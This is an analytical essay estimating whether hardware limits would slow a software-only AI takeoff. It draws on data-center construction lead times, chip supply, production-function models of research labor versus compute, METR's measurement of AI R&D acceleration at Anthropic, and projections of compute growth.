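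Microsoft didn't name the partners whose data centers were delayed. The research firm Aterio thinks they may include IREN and Nebius, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of a Business Insider article. An October 21 image of one IREN building in Texas showed no backup generators or cooling. Aterio expects about 140 MW of a second DataOne project in New Jersey to slip to 2027. DataOne had trouble getting permits for its generators, and then for the fuel cells it chose instead. IREN has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

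This delay is modest for a company of Microsoft's size. At Epoch AI's prices, $5 billion buys about 130 MW of complete data center, or a little over 400 MW if the money was for buildings alone. Microsoft added a gigawatt in the first three months of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q3 FY 2026 Earnings Show Cloud Growth, With Capacity Still Tight*.

Construction labor could become a tighter limit. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Dwarkesh Podcast scales that up to 417,000 people for 100 GW. The United States has 800,000 electricians. If builders assemble more of the equipment in factories, they will need fewer people on site.

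### Chips and memory

Epoch AI's figure of half a year for buying tens of thousands of chips applies only if the manufacturer can make them. A developer can place the order during construction, so this stage adds no time to the total at a new site.

The wait for chips is much longer when the factories are full. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years. The machines, mostly from ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and raise the share of chips that work. A new leading-edge factory takes four or five years, including about three for construction (TSMC's estimate for its Arizona plant) and the rest for permits and preparation.

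A chip factory paid for today won't make chips for years, and money is not the main obstacle. Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for everything TSMC invested in the previous three years, according to a calculation by Dwarkesh Podcast.

A finished AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor and a packaging step that joins the two. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity delays the chip. The International Energy Agency's outlook lists packaging, memory and power equipment among the shortages limiting data-center growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In a SemiAnalysis forecast that Dwarkesh Podcast cites, China's chip shipments would fall from one year to the next, mainly for lack of domestically made memory.

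Despite the shortages, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the compute in those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

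Outsiders can learn little about this stage beyond those sales figures, which show how much compute left the factories but not which buildings it went to.

### From delivery to operation

Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI allows 150 days for workers to finish the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If satellite images show no cooling or power equipment by then, the analysts push the opening date back. Futurum Group reports that in the first months of 2026 Microsoft cut the last part of this stage, the time between a chip's arrival and its first use, by nearly 20%. New chip designs can lengthen that time because engineers have to debug them. At Denton, a redesign of Nvidia's GB200 system contributed to the delay.

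Outsiders can't easily tell whether a finished building is operating. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were. *Where are all the data centers*, a skeptical account from Where's Your Ed At that relies on unnamed sources, counted only two operating buildings, plus a third that was complete but had "barely any gear inside it".

Epoch AI's later figures fit the lower count better. They show 250,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene in late March, which is two buildings' worth, and four buildings' worth only on May 23, so the April estimate was about five weeks early. But the skeptics' doubts about the rest of the campus were exaggerated. Epoch AI's figures show 824 MW of IT power running there by early November, which matches all eight buildings at the skeptics' figure of 103 MW each.

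### How long whole sites take

Sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data center can take two years or less.

The two largest finished examples are close to that. Colossus 2 first appears in Epoch AI's data at the end of February 2025, with no chips. It had 280,000 H100-equivalents by October of that year, and by November 2026, at most 20 months after it first appeared, it was drawing more than a gigawatt, including cooling. Abilene, begun in the second quarter of 2024, took up to two and a half years to pass a gigawatt. These times are approximate because new images and permits appear only occasionally.

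Epoch AI lists five of the other Stargate sites as due in the last quarter of 2028, about three years after work began. The shared date looks more like a common deadline than five separate forecasts.

In 2025 Epoch AI put the lead times into one table and used them to predict a slowdown. The investments are in US dollars.

| What the developer must do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
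| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead time grows by four or five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases, so the estimate is about one extra year per tenfold increase. Epoch AI acknowledged that the true effect might be half as large.

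The forecast started with OpenAI's compute, which was worth over $15 billion and growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. But with longer lead times, investors who pay for growth in steps would wait longer to see the revenue from each step, and the accumulated delays would push the trillion-dollar mark back to about 2035.

Nothing like that had happened by the end of 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling, according to Epoch AI. Spending that started at $15 billion in mid-2025 and tripled each year would reach a trillion dollars in 2029, earlier than even the forecast without delays. Worldwide growth did slow after 2023, when quarterly additions of compute were rising about sixfold a year, but that was before the forecast. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since, but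 they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The lead times in the table were about right, but the assumption that investors would wait was weak. A long lead time slows growth only if companies finish one expansion before they order the next, and they didn't. Work at the other six Stargate sites began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when Abilene had at most two of its eight buildings running. A company can keep starting new sites before earlier ones are finished for as long as lenders will fund them, but it has to commit to each site years before it knows what the site will earn.

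Growth could still slow later. Most data-center construction so far has used chips from existing factories, and the longest lead times in the table are for new factories.

### Bare land and a powered, empty building

Suppose a developer wants another 250,000 H100-equivalents. It could start on bare land, or it could use a building it already owns, with power and cooling in place but no chips. The durations below are assumptions, chosen to fit the cases above:

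- 12 months for permits, then 8 months for the shell and cooling
- 24 months for on-site power, which the developer orders on the first day
- *c* months for chips, also ordered on the first day
- 5 months to finish the interior and install the chips in a new building, or 3 months in the one that already has power and cooling

Since permits, power and chips proceed in parallel, the total on bare land depends on the slowest of them:

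bare land = max(12 + 8, 24, *c*) + 5

powered building = *c* + 3

| Wait for chips | Bare land | Powered building | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the developer already has them | 29 months | 3 months | 26 months |
| 6 months: a normal order | 29 months | 9 months | 20 months |
| 24 months: a factory upgrade comes first | 29 months | 27 months | 2 months |
| 54 months: a new factory comes first | 59 months | 57 months | 2 months |

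Once the land, power and building are ready, the developer is waiting almost entirely for chips. A powered building cuts the wait from well over two years to nine months if chips are available, but saves almost no time if the chip factories are full. Slower power would change only the bare-land column. If the turbines took three years, the first three totals in that column would rise to 41 months.

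Work on bare land is also easier to see from outside. Crews start clearing the ground after about 12 months, so satellite images can show about 17 months of work before the chips run. At the powered building, trucks deliver the racks and the exterior doesn't change.

A developer's wait for chips depends on how many it wants. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped eight times as much TPU compute as this project needs, so a six-month wait is reasonable for a buyer that can pay. The hypothetical developer that wanted to go from 2 million to 10 million H100-equivalents would need a full year of Broadcom's TPU shipments at that rate. If several companies tried this at once, the two-year wait would be more realistic, no matter how many empty buildings they had.

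## Estimating how much compute a takeoff would need

The previous section assumed that a hypothetical developer needed five times its existing compute, but nobody has measured the real multiple. Analysts can count chips from sales and time construction from satellite images, but to estimate how much compute a takeoff needs, they have to extrapolate from factory statistics, guesses about AI companies' research spending, and one year of unusually fast AI progress. Their views imply estimates that differ by roughly a factor of a hundred, which makes this the least certain number in the comparison.

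### Researchers, experiments and training runs

AI research uses compute to run the AI researchers, to run their experiments and to train new models.

Compute for running the AI researchers is the least likely to run short. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a takeoff that starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that means 30,000 systems doing as much thinking as 900,000 people. Chan and colleagues' estimate for a leading developer was in the millions, so the chips needed to run these systems are probably already in operation.

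How much compute experiments need is more contentious. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model with it to find out whether it works. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. If that is typical, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to test their ideas on.

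The compute needed for training runs could also limit a takeoff. Some improvements give most of their benefit only in very large runs, so a developer that finds one needs more training compute to get that benefit.

Davidson and Houlden expect plentiful research labor to make up for much of the missing compute. Epoch AI leans toward thinking that experiments and training runs will hold progress back. Much of this disagreement is about the value of one parameter in an economic formula.

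### How far extra researchers can go on fixed compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, borrows the formula from economists, who call it a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

*Y* = [*wK*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − *w*)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

- *Y* is the pace of AI software progress, with today's pace as 1.
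- *K* is the compute available for research, with today's amount as 1.
- *L* is research labor, human and AI together, with today's amount as 1.
- *w* is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Davidson uses 0.5.
- ρ (rho) measures how well labor and compute can replace each other.

If ρ is negative, labor and compute are complements, like bakers and ovens. Past some point, hiring more bakers achieves little without another oven. If ρ is zero, extra labor always helps, but each addition helps less. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead.

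Now hold compute fixed at *K* = 1 and set ρ to −0.2. The formula becomes

*Y* = [0.5 + 0.5*L*<sup>−0.2</sup>]<sup>−5</sup>

With a hundred times as much labor, *L*<sup>−0.2</sup> is about 0.40 and progress is 6 times as fast as today. With a million times as much, it is 24 times as fast. As labor grows without limit, *L*<sup>−0.2</sup> approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32 times today's, which Davidson rounds to about 30. On today's compute, no number of AI researchers, however capable, could push progress past that speed.

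For any negative ρ, the cap is 2 raised to the power 1/|ρ|, so small changes in ρ move it a long way:

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with a million times the labor | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, according to Davidson, which gives caps from about 2 to about 100.

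For ρ between −0.2 and 0, a hundredfold increase in labor speeds up progress 6 to 10 times, so the choice of ρ makes little difference at first. A millionfold increase speeds it up 24 to 1,000 times over the same range. A shortage of compute could therefore go almost unnoticed early in a takeoff and still stop it later.

More compute raises the cap in proportion. At ρ = −0.2, ten times the research compute would lift it from 32 to 320.

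### Returns to research effort

A high cap permits fast progress, but progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI software speeds up the search for the next one by more than the rising difficulty of finding it slows the search down.

Davidson and Houlden write this as an equation for the growth rate of software quality, *S*:

growth rate of *S* = *aR*<sup>λ</sup>*S*<sup>−β</sup>

Here *R* is research effort, the combined effect of labor and compute, and *a* is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

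Once AI does the research, better software means proportionally more labor. Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed and assume that ρ is zero, so research effort grows as *S*<sup>1−*w*</sup>, where *w* is again the weight on compute. Putting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to *S*<sup>λ(1−*w*)−β</sup>. Progress accelerates if that exponent is positive, which is the same as saying that

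*r* = λ(1 − *w*)/β

is greater than 1. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of *r* runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

With illustrative values of λ = 0.6 and *w* = 0.5, the median *r* of 1.2 makes each doubling of software quality take about 3% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates only slightly. If *r* is 0.4, each doubling takes about 37% longer than the one before, and the takeoff fizzles.

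A negative ρ makes this condition harder to meet. As progress nears its cap, extra labor adds almost nothing to research effort, so *r* falls toward zero. Ideas still get harder to find, and progress slows again.

Epoch AI's researchers have estimated these returns from OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. If software improved at a steady rate over that period, λ/β equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. They used continuous annual rates of 1.1 for software (a tripling each year), 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, and gave compute a weight of 0.67:

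λ/β = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

With compute fixed, only labor's 0.33 counts, and *r* comes out at about 0.3, far too low for an acceleration.

But this result is sensitive to its inputs. Epoch AI has since raised its best guess for software progress to about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. With tenfold progress in the same calculation, *r* is about 0.7. If labor and compute are also weighted equally, it is about 1.1. Public data aren't enough to establish which weights are right, and whether the takeoff accelerates depends on that choice.

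Davidson and Houlden ran simulations across their ranges for *r* and two other inputs. One is how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research (2 to 32 times, with a median of 8). The other is how far software can improve before it hits fundamental limits (a factor of a million to 10<sup>16</sup>).

| Progress at recent rates | Compressed into a year or less | Compressed into four months or less |
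|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The first column refers to progress from software and compute together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has contributed half, so matching three years of total progress with software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its assumption that compute stops growing is conservative, because chips will keep arriving during a takeoff. Its assumption that ρ is zero biases the result in the opposite direction, because it means a shortage of compute can lower the initial speed-up and *r* but can never impose the cap that the skeptics expect.

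### Do experiments hold progress back?

In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI relied on a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that, at that value, a software-only takeoff would fizzle out before software became even ten times as efficient. It also said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

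Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide. In the studies behind such estimates, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies about twofold, while a takeoff would multiply research labor by thousands or millions. Extra factory workers are also no smarter than the existing ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was, in effect, that a company would progress six times faster if its typical researcher were as good as its best.

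He also argues that estimates of ρ are closer to zero over long periods, because firms reorganize around whatever they have plenty of. Factories take years to do this, but fast-thinking AI researchers might take days or weeks, by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping unpromising ones early.

Better software also lets a developer run more experiments on the same chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many at a given level of capability. One objection is that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, each using perhaps 1% of a company's compute, and that fixed compute allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute.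 This is probably his best argument, but total compute grew enormously during those years, so it doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI developers could increase effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) by a factor of 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's newsletter argues for a more skeptical view, but its estimate of about 15% for software progress of the same size in a year is within Davidson's range.

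Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objects to how Davidson calibrated the formula. Setting both labor and compute to 1 today assumes that neither is much scarcer than the other. But compute for AI experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while labor has grown by a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should already have become a severe bottleneck, and it would be an odd coincidence for them to balance now.

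Suppose ρ is −0.4 and compute and labor are in balance today. Thirteen years ago, compute was 100 million times smaller and labor about 3,000 times smaller. The formula then implies that an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would have sped up AI progress back then by only about 4%, which is hard to believe.

Davidson answered that the balance today isn't just an assumption, since AI companies pay very high salaries and also want more chips. He accepted that the history is evidence against the simple formula and suggests ρ is above −0.2. He thought it was weaker evidence against a version that replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number hasn't grown nearly as much as compute.

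### What the laboratory data show

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly, using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the price of labor relative to compute. If companies shift strongly toward whichever input becomes cheaper, labor and compute are substitutes.

Their version with raw compute gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1, the level at which compute stops imposing a cap. Their version with near-frontier experiments gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

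The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply over the period while wages stayed roughly level. Companies bought so much more compute that it looks like a substitute for staff. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models, which rose because those models grew so fast. Companies kept paying for those experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them.

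Whitfill and Wu prefer the second version and say that compute could be a major bottleneck. They also caution against relying on this version too heavily, because they had only one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. In practice, this nearly fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. The second version depends on that number, so the error affects it most.

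Another problem, according to Epoch AI, is that some of the progress credited to software may have come from larger training runs. It discusses *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extending the trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times.

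Developers got from 6.3 to 26 by using more compute, without inventing anything new. If most past progress came about this way, models such as Davidson and Houlden's mistakenly attribute gains from scale to research effort, and AI researchers who can't enlarge their training runs will make much less progress than the historical record suggests.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the largest figure extrapolates by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI also points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. After looking into the question, it considers a software-only takeoff less likely than it did before, but doesn't rule one out.

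Epoch AI's researchers would like to replace these arguments with experiments. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and count the useful innovations from each group. It could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or measure how much progress comes from better data. If AI can keep improving the data, a software-only takeoff might need little extra training compute. But a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as a leading model, so only a few companies could run it, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

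### A doubling at Anthropic

By late 2026, AI was doing enough research that outsiders could look directly for a speed-up in AI R&D. The main attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had people at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing.

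Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

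METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part an analyst would most want for estimating ρ.

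In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the researchers themselves. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if software alone has doubled the overall pace of progress, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and that ρ is zero, so she squares this range to get a 4- to 9-fold increase in labor. She then raises the estimate to around 10 because ideas have become harder to find during the faster period. When asked informally, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12.

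This agreement is only weak evidence about ρ. Suppose software progress became 2.5 times as fast with experiment compute fixed. The production function would then require about 6 times as much labor if ρ is 0, 8 times if ρ is −0.2 and 11 times if ρ is −0.4. The staff's guess of 12 times is far too rough to distinguish between these values. The speedup would rule out only values as low as −1, because at those values extra labor can at most double the pace of progress.

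Experiment compute probably wasn't fixed, either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers much more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. He uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. With compute fixed, a 2.5-fold speed-up requires 5.3 times the labor, but if compute grows in proportion to labor, it requires only 2.5 times as much of each. AI then accounts for 55% of their joint effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute.

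METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different use of the chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that one Anthropic researcher said ideas and compute, no longer code, limited the staff. It also identifies the argument's main weakness, which is Tadepalli's assumption that each additional chip costs Anthropic the same, although chips for experiments may have to come from customers or training runs. If that cost rises steeply, Anthropic would have added less compute, and AI would account for more of the acceleration.

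Tadepalli has no records of the extra compute and infers it from incentives. But the objection is serious for anyone using METR's result to predict a software-only takeoff. If the doubling needed much more experiment compute, continuing it may need even more.

AI's own research may also have contributed less to the acceleration than METR believes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, long before AI could do much research. This speed-up roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that it came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's didn't show one until late 2025. Anthropic may have gotten the same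 one-time benefit later. METR also thinks causes other than AI contributed to the late-2025 acceleration, but it saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

METR's second analysis uses the pretraining loss that OpenAI published for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better.

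Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

A fall in loss can come from better algorithms, better data or a bigger training run, and the curve alone can't show which. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require AIs to have done the research. On this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, and started using compute it already had but couldn't previously use well for pretraining. The explanation relies partly on guesses about which model is which, but it fits the timing.

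*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, quotes a METR employee who thinks that gains in compute efficiency, as opposed to more compute, are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. That would support the software-only view, but it is a social media remark with no figures.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and cautioned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The capability indexes didn't show the same break as OpenAI's loss. METR has suggested a possible explanation for this difference, only as a hypothesis, which is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*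 (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary.

The most useful missing figure is how much compute each company gave to experiments and to training each month. An analyst could use it to at least estimate how much progress came from the chips. Until that figure is available, both of METR's analyses are evidence that AI progress has sped up, but much weaker evidence that it could keep speeding up on the same hardware.

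### Three cases to carry forward

The production function can turn these views into rough amounts of compute. Suppose that AI multiplies research labor by 1,000. Davidson and Houlden's three years of progress in one year requires software to improve 6 times as fast as usual, and ten years in one requires 20 times. With equal weights on labor and compute, solving the formula for compute gives

*K* = [2*Y*<sup>ρ</sup> − *L*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

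The table shows the research compute needed, as a multiple of what the developer has at onset. A figure below 1 means the developer already has more than enough.

| ρ | For software progress 6 times as fast | For software progress 20 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| −1 | 3.0 | 10 |

These are minimums, because they leave out larger training runs and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They still cover the first two of the three cases below. All three cases are round numbers for testing the hardware count, not forecasts.

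In the first case, a takeoff needs only the compute available at onset. Davidson and Houlden's model supports this, and so does Davidson's range for ρ if the takeoff is fairly modest. METR did not find a bottleneck, which adds some support, but only for the next year.

In the second case, it needs ten times as much compute. This fits Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing. At ρ = −0.4, a twentyfold pace takes about five times the research compute, and larger training runs could easily double that. At ρ = −1, the experiments alone take ten times the research compute.

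In the third case, a takeoff needs a hundred times as much compute. This fits Epoch AI's argument about scale, if software improvements pay off only in ever larger training runs. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with hardware contributing a factor of √10, or about 3.2 (half the growth on a log scale). If a takeoff still needs that contribution from hardware, four years' worth of progress takes 3.2<sup>4</sup>, or about 100, times the training compute, however quickly the AI researchers think. Whitfill and Wu's version with near-frontier experiments can lead to the same figure, because running 20 times as many experiments, each five times as large, also takes 100 times the compute.

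The first case implies no hardware delay, and the other two imply a delay only if the extra compute isn't already running when the takeoff begins. A single takeoff could also pass through all three, since a value of ρ slightly below zero barely slows the early stages but can halt the later ones. The evidence from 2026 makes the first case more plausible for the beginning of a takeoff, but it provides very little information about how far the takeoff could go before it needed more chips.

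## Testing whether compute has been built ahead of need

To compare what a takeoff needs with what exists, an analyst also has to know how fast compute grows. Suppose a takeoff needs *N* times the compute that its developer has at onset, and the developer's compute doubles every *d* months. Then

hardware delay = log<sub>2</sub>(*N*) × *d*

The logarithm counts the doublings. Tenfold growth takes about 3.3 of them and hundredfold growth about 6.6, so the three cases give these delays:

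| Compute needed, as a multiple of compute at onset | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 100 | 47 months | 60 months | 80 months |

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it has doubled every seven months. Growth was slower in the latest year. Capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which is a doubling time of just under nine months.

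A yearly doubling is close to what one financial forecast implies, though it may look pessimistic. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs baseline in which AI capital expenditure rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or 16% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023. If both rates hold, and the stock of chips has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, the stock will take about 42 months to grow tenfold.

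Individual developers' compute has grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute rose 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It doubled about every six months, and at that pace would grow tenfold in 20 months.

But a company's compute can't grow faster than the world's forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Within five years they have about 80%, and after that they can grow little faster than the chip industry. A hundredfold increase takes years, so the 7- and 9-month columns are a safer guide to it than OpenAI's own record.

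### Compute ordered before the takeoff begins

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a site ordered on the day the takeoff begins won't help the developer until year three. Most of the compute that starts running in the first two years will be at sites where work began before the takeoff. A 23-month delay therefore doesn't mean 23 months of new construction that outsiders could notice.

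If compute keeps doubling every *d* months and sites take *L* months to build, the sites already under way at onset will eventually raise the total to 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup> times what it was. With *L* at 24 months:

| Doubling time | Compute after 24 months, as a multiple of onset | Further growth needed for tenfold | Further growth needed for hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 10.8 | None | 9.3 times |
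| 9 months | 6.3 | 1.6 times | 16 times |
| 12 months | 4.0 | 2.5 times | 25 times |

In the top row, the tenfold case comes with a delay of almost two years but requires no extra buildings. An outsider watching for unusual construction would see none, because it appears only if the need exceeds the committed pipeline. If it does, as in every row of the hundredfold case, the extra sites start after onset, so an outsider could use them to confirm that a takeoff is under way but not to predict it.

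The table assumes that developers have started enough sites to keep growth on trend, but the visible sites don't quite show that. The compute under construction at the sites Epoch AI tracks would raise their total about 2.4-fold by spring 2028, doubling it roughly every 13 months, which is close to the table's bottom row. The projections are incomplete, so the true pipeline is probably larger. Still, the sites now under construction don't cover a tenfold need, and contracts for later sites would have to supply the rest.

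### OpenAI's power targets

OpenAI is a good test case because it has disclosed its past power capacity and its plans are fairly well known. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5–6 GW at the end of 2026. It also cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, and uses 12 GW as an illustration. OpenAI's target for 2030 is 30 GW.

Power alone understates the growth, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in hardware energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. Records for the largest single site point to nearly the same figure. The record for compute has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, so compute per watt has grown by

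2<sup>12/7</sup> ÷ 2<sup>12/10</sup> ≈ 1.43 times a year

Some published figures are much larger. According to Axios' *Future of Energy*, Nvidia's Rubin chips could deliver up to 10 times the performance per watt of its Blackwell chips, and Blackwell up to 50 times that of the earlier Hopper generation. The specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) imply a gain of only about 1.8 times from Hopper to Blackwell, because a Blackwell GB200 does 2.53 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, a Hopper chip, and draws 1.44 times the power. The larger figures presumably describe particular inference tasks that suit the new chips, so they shouldn't be used to count H100-equivalents.

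Suppose that a takeoff begins at the end of 2026, when OpenAI has 5.5 GW, and that compute per watt improves by 40% a year across its whole fleet.

| End of year | Power | Power, relative to onset | Compute per watt, relative to onset | Compute, relative to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 GW | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 12 GW | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 5.5 | 3.8 | 21 |

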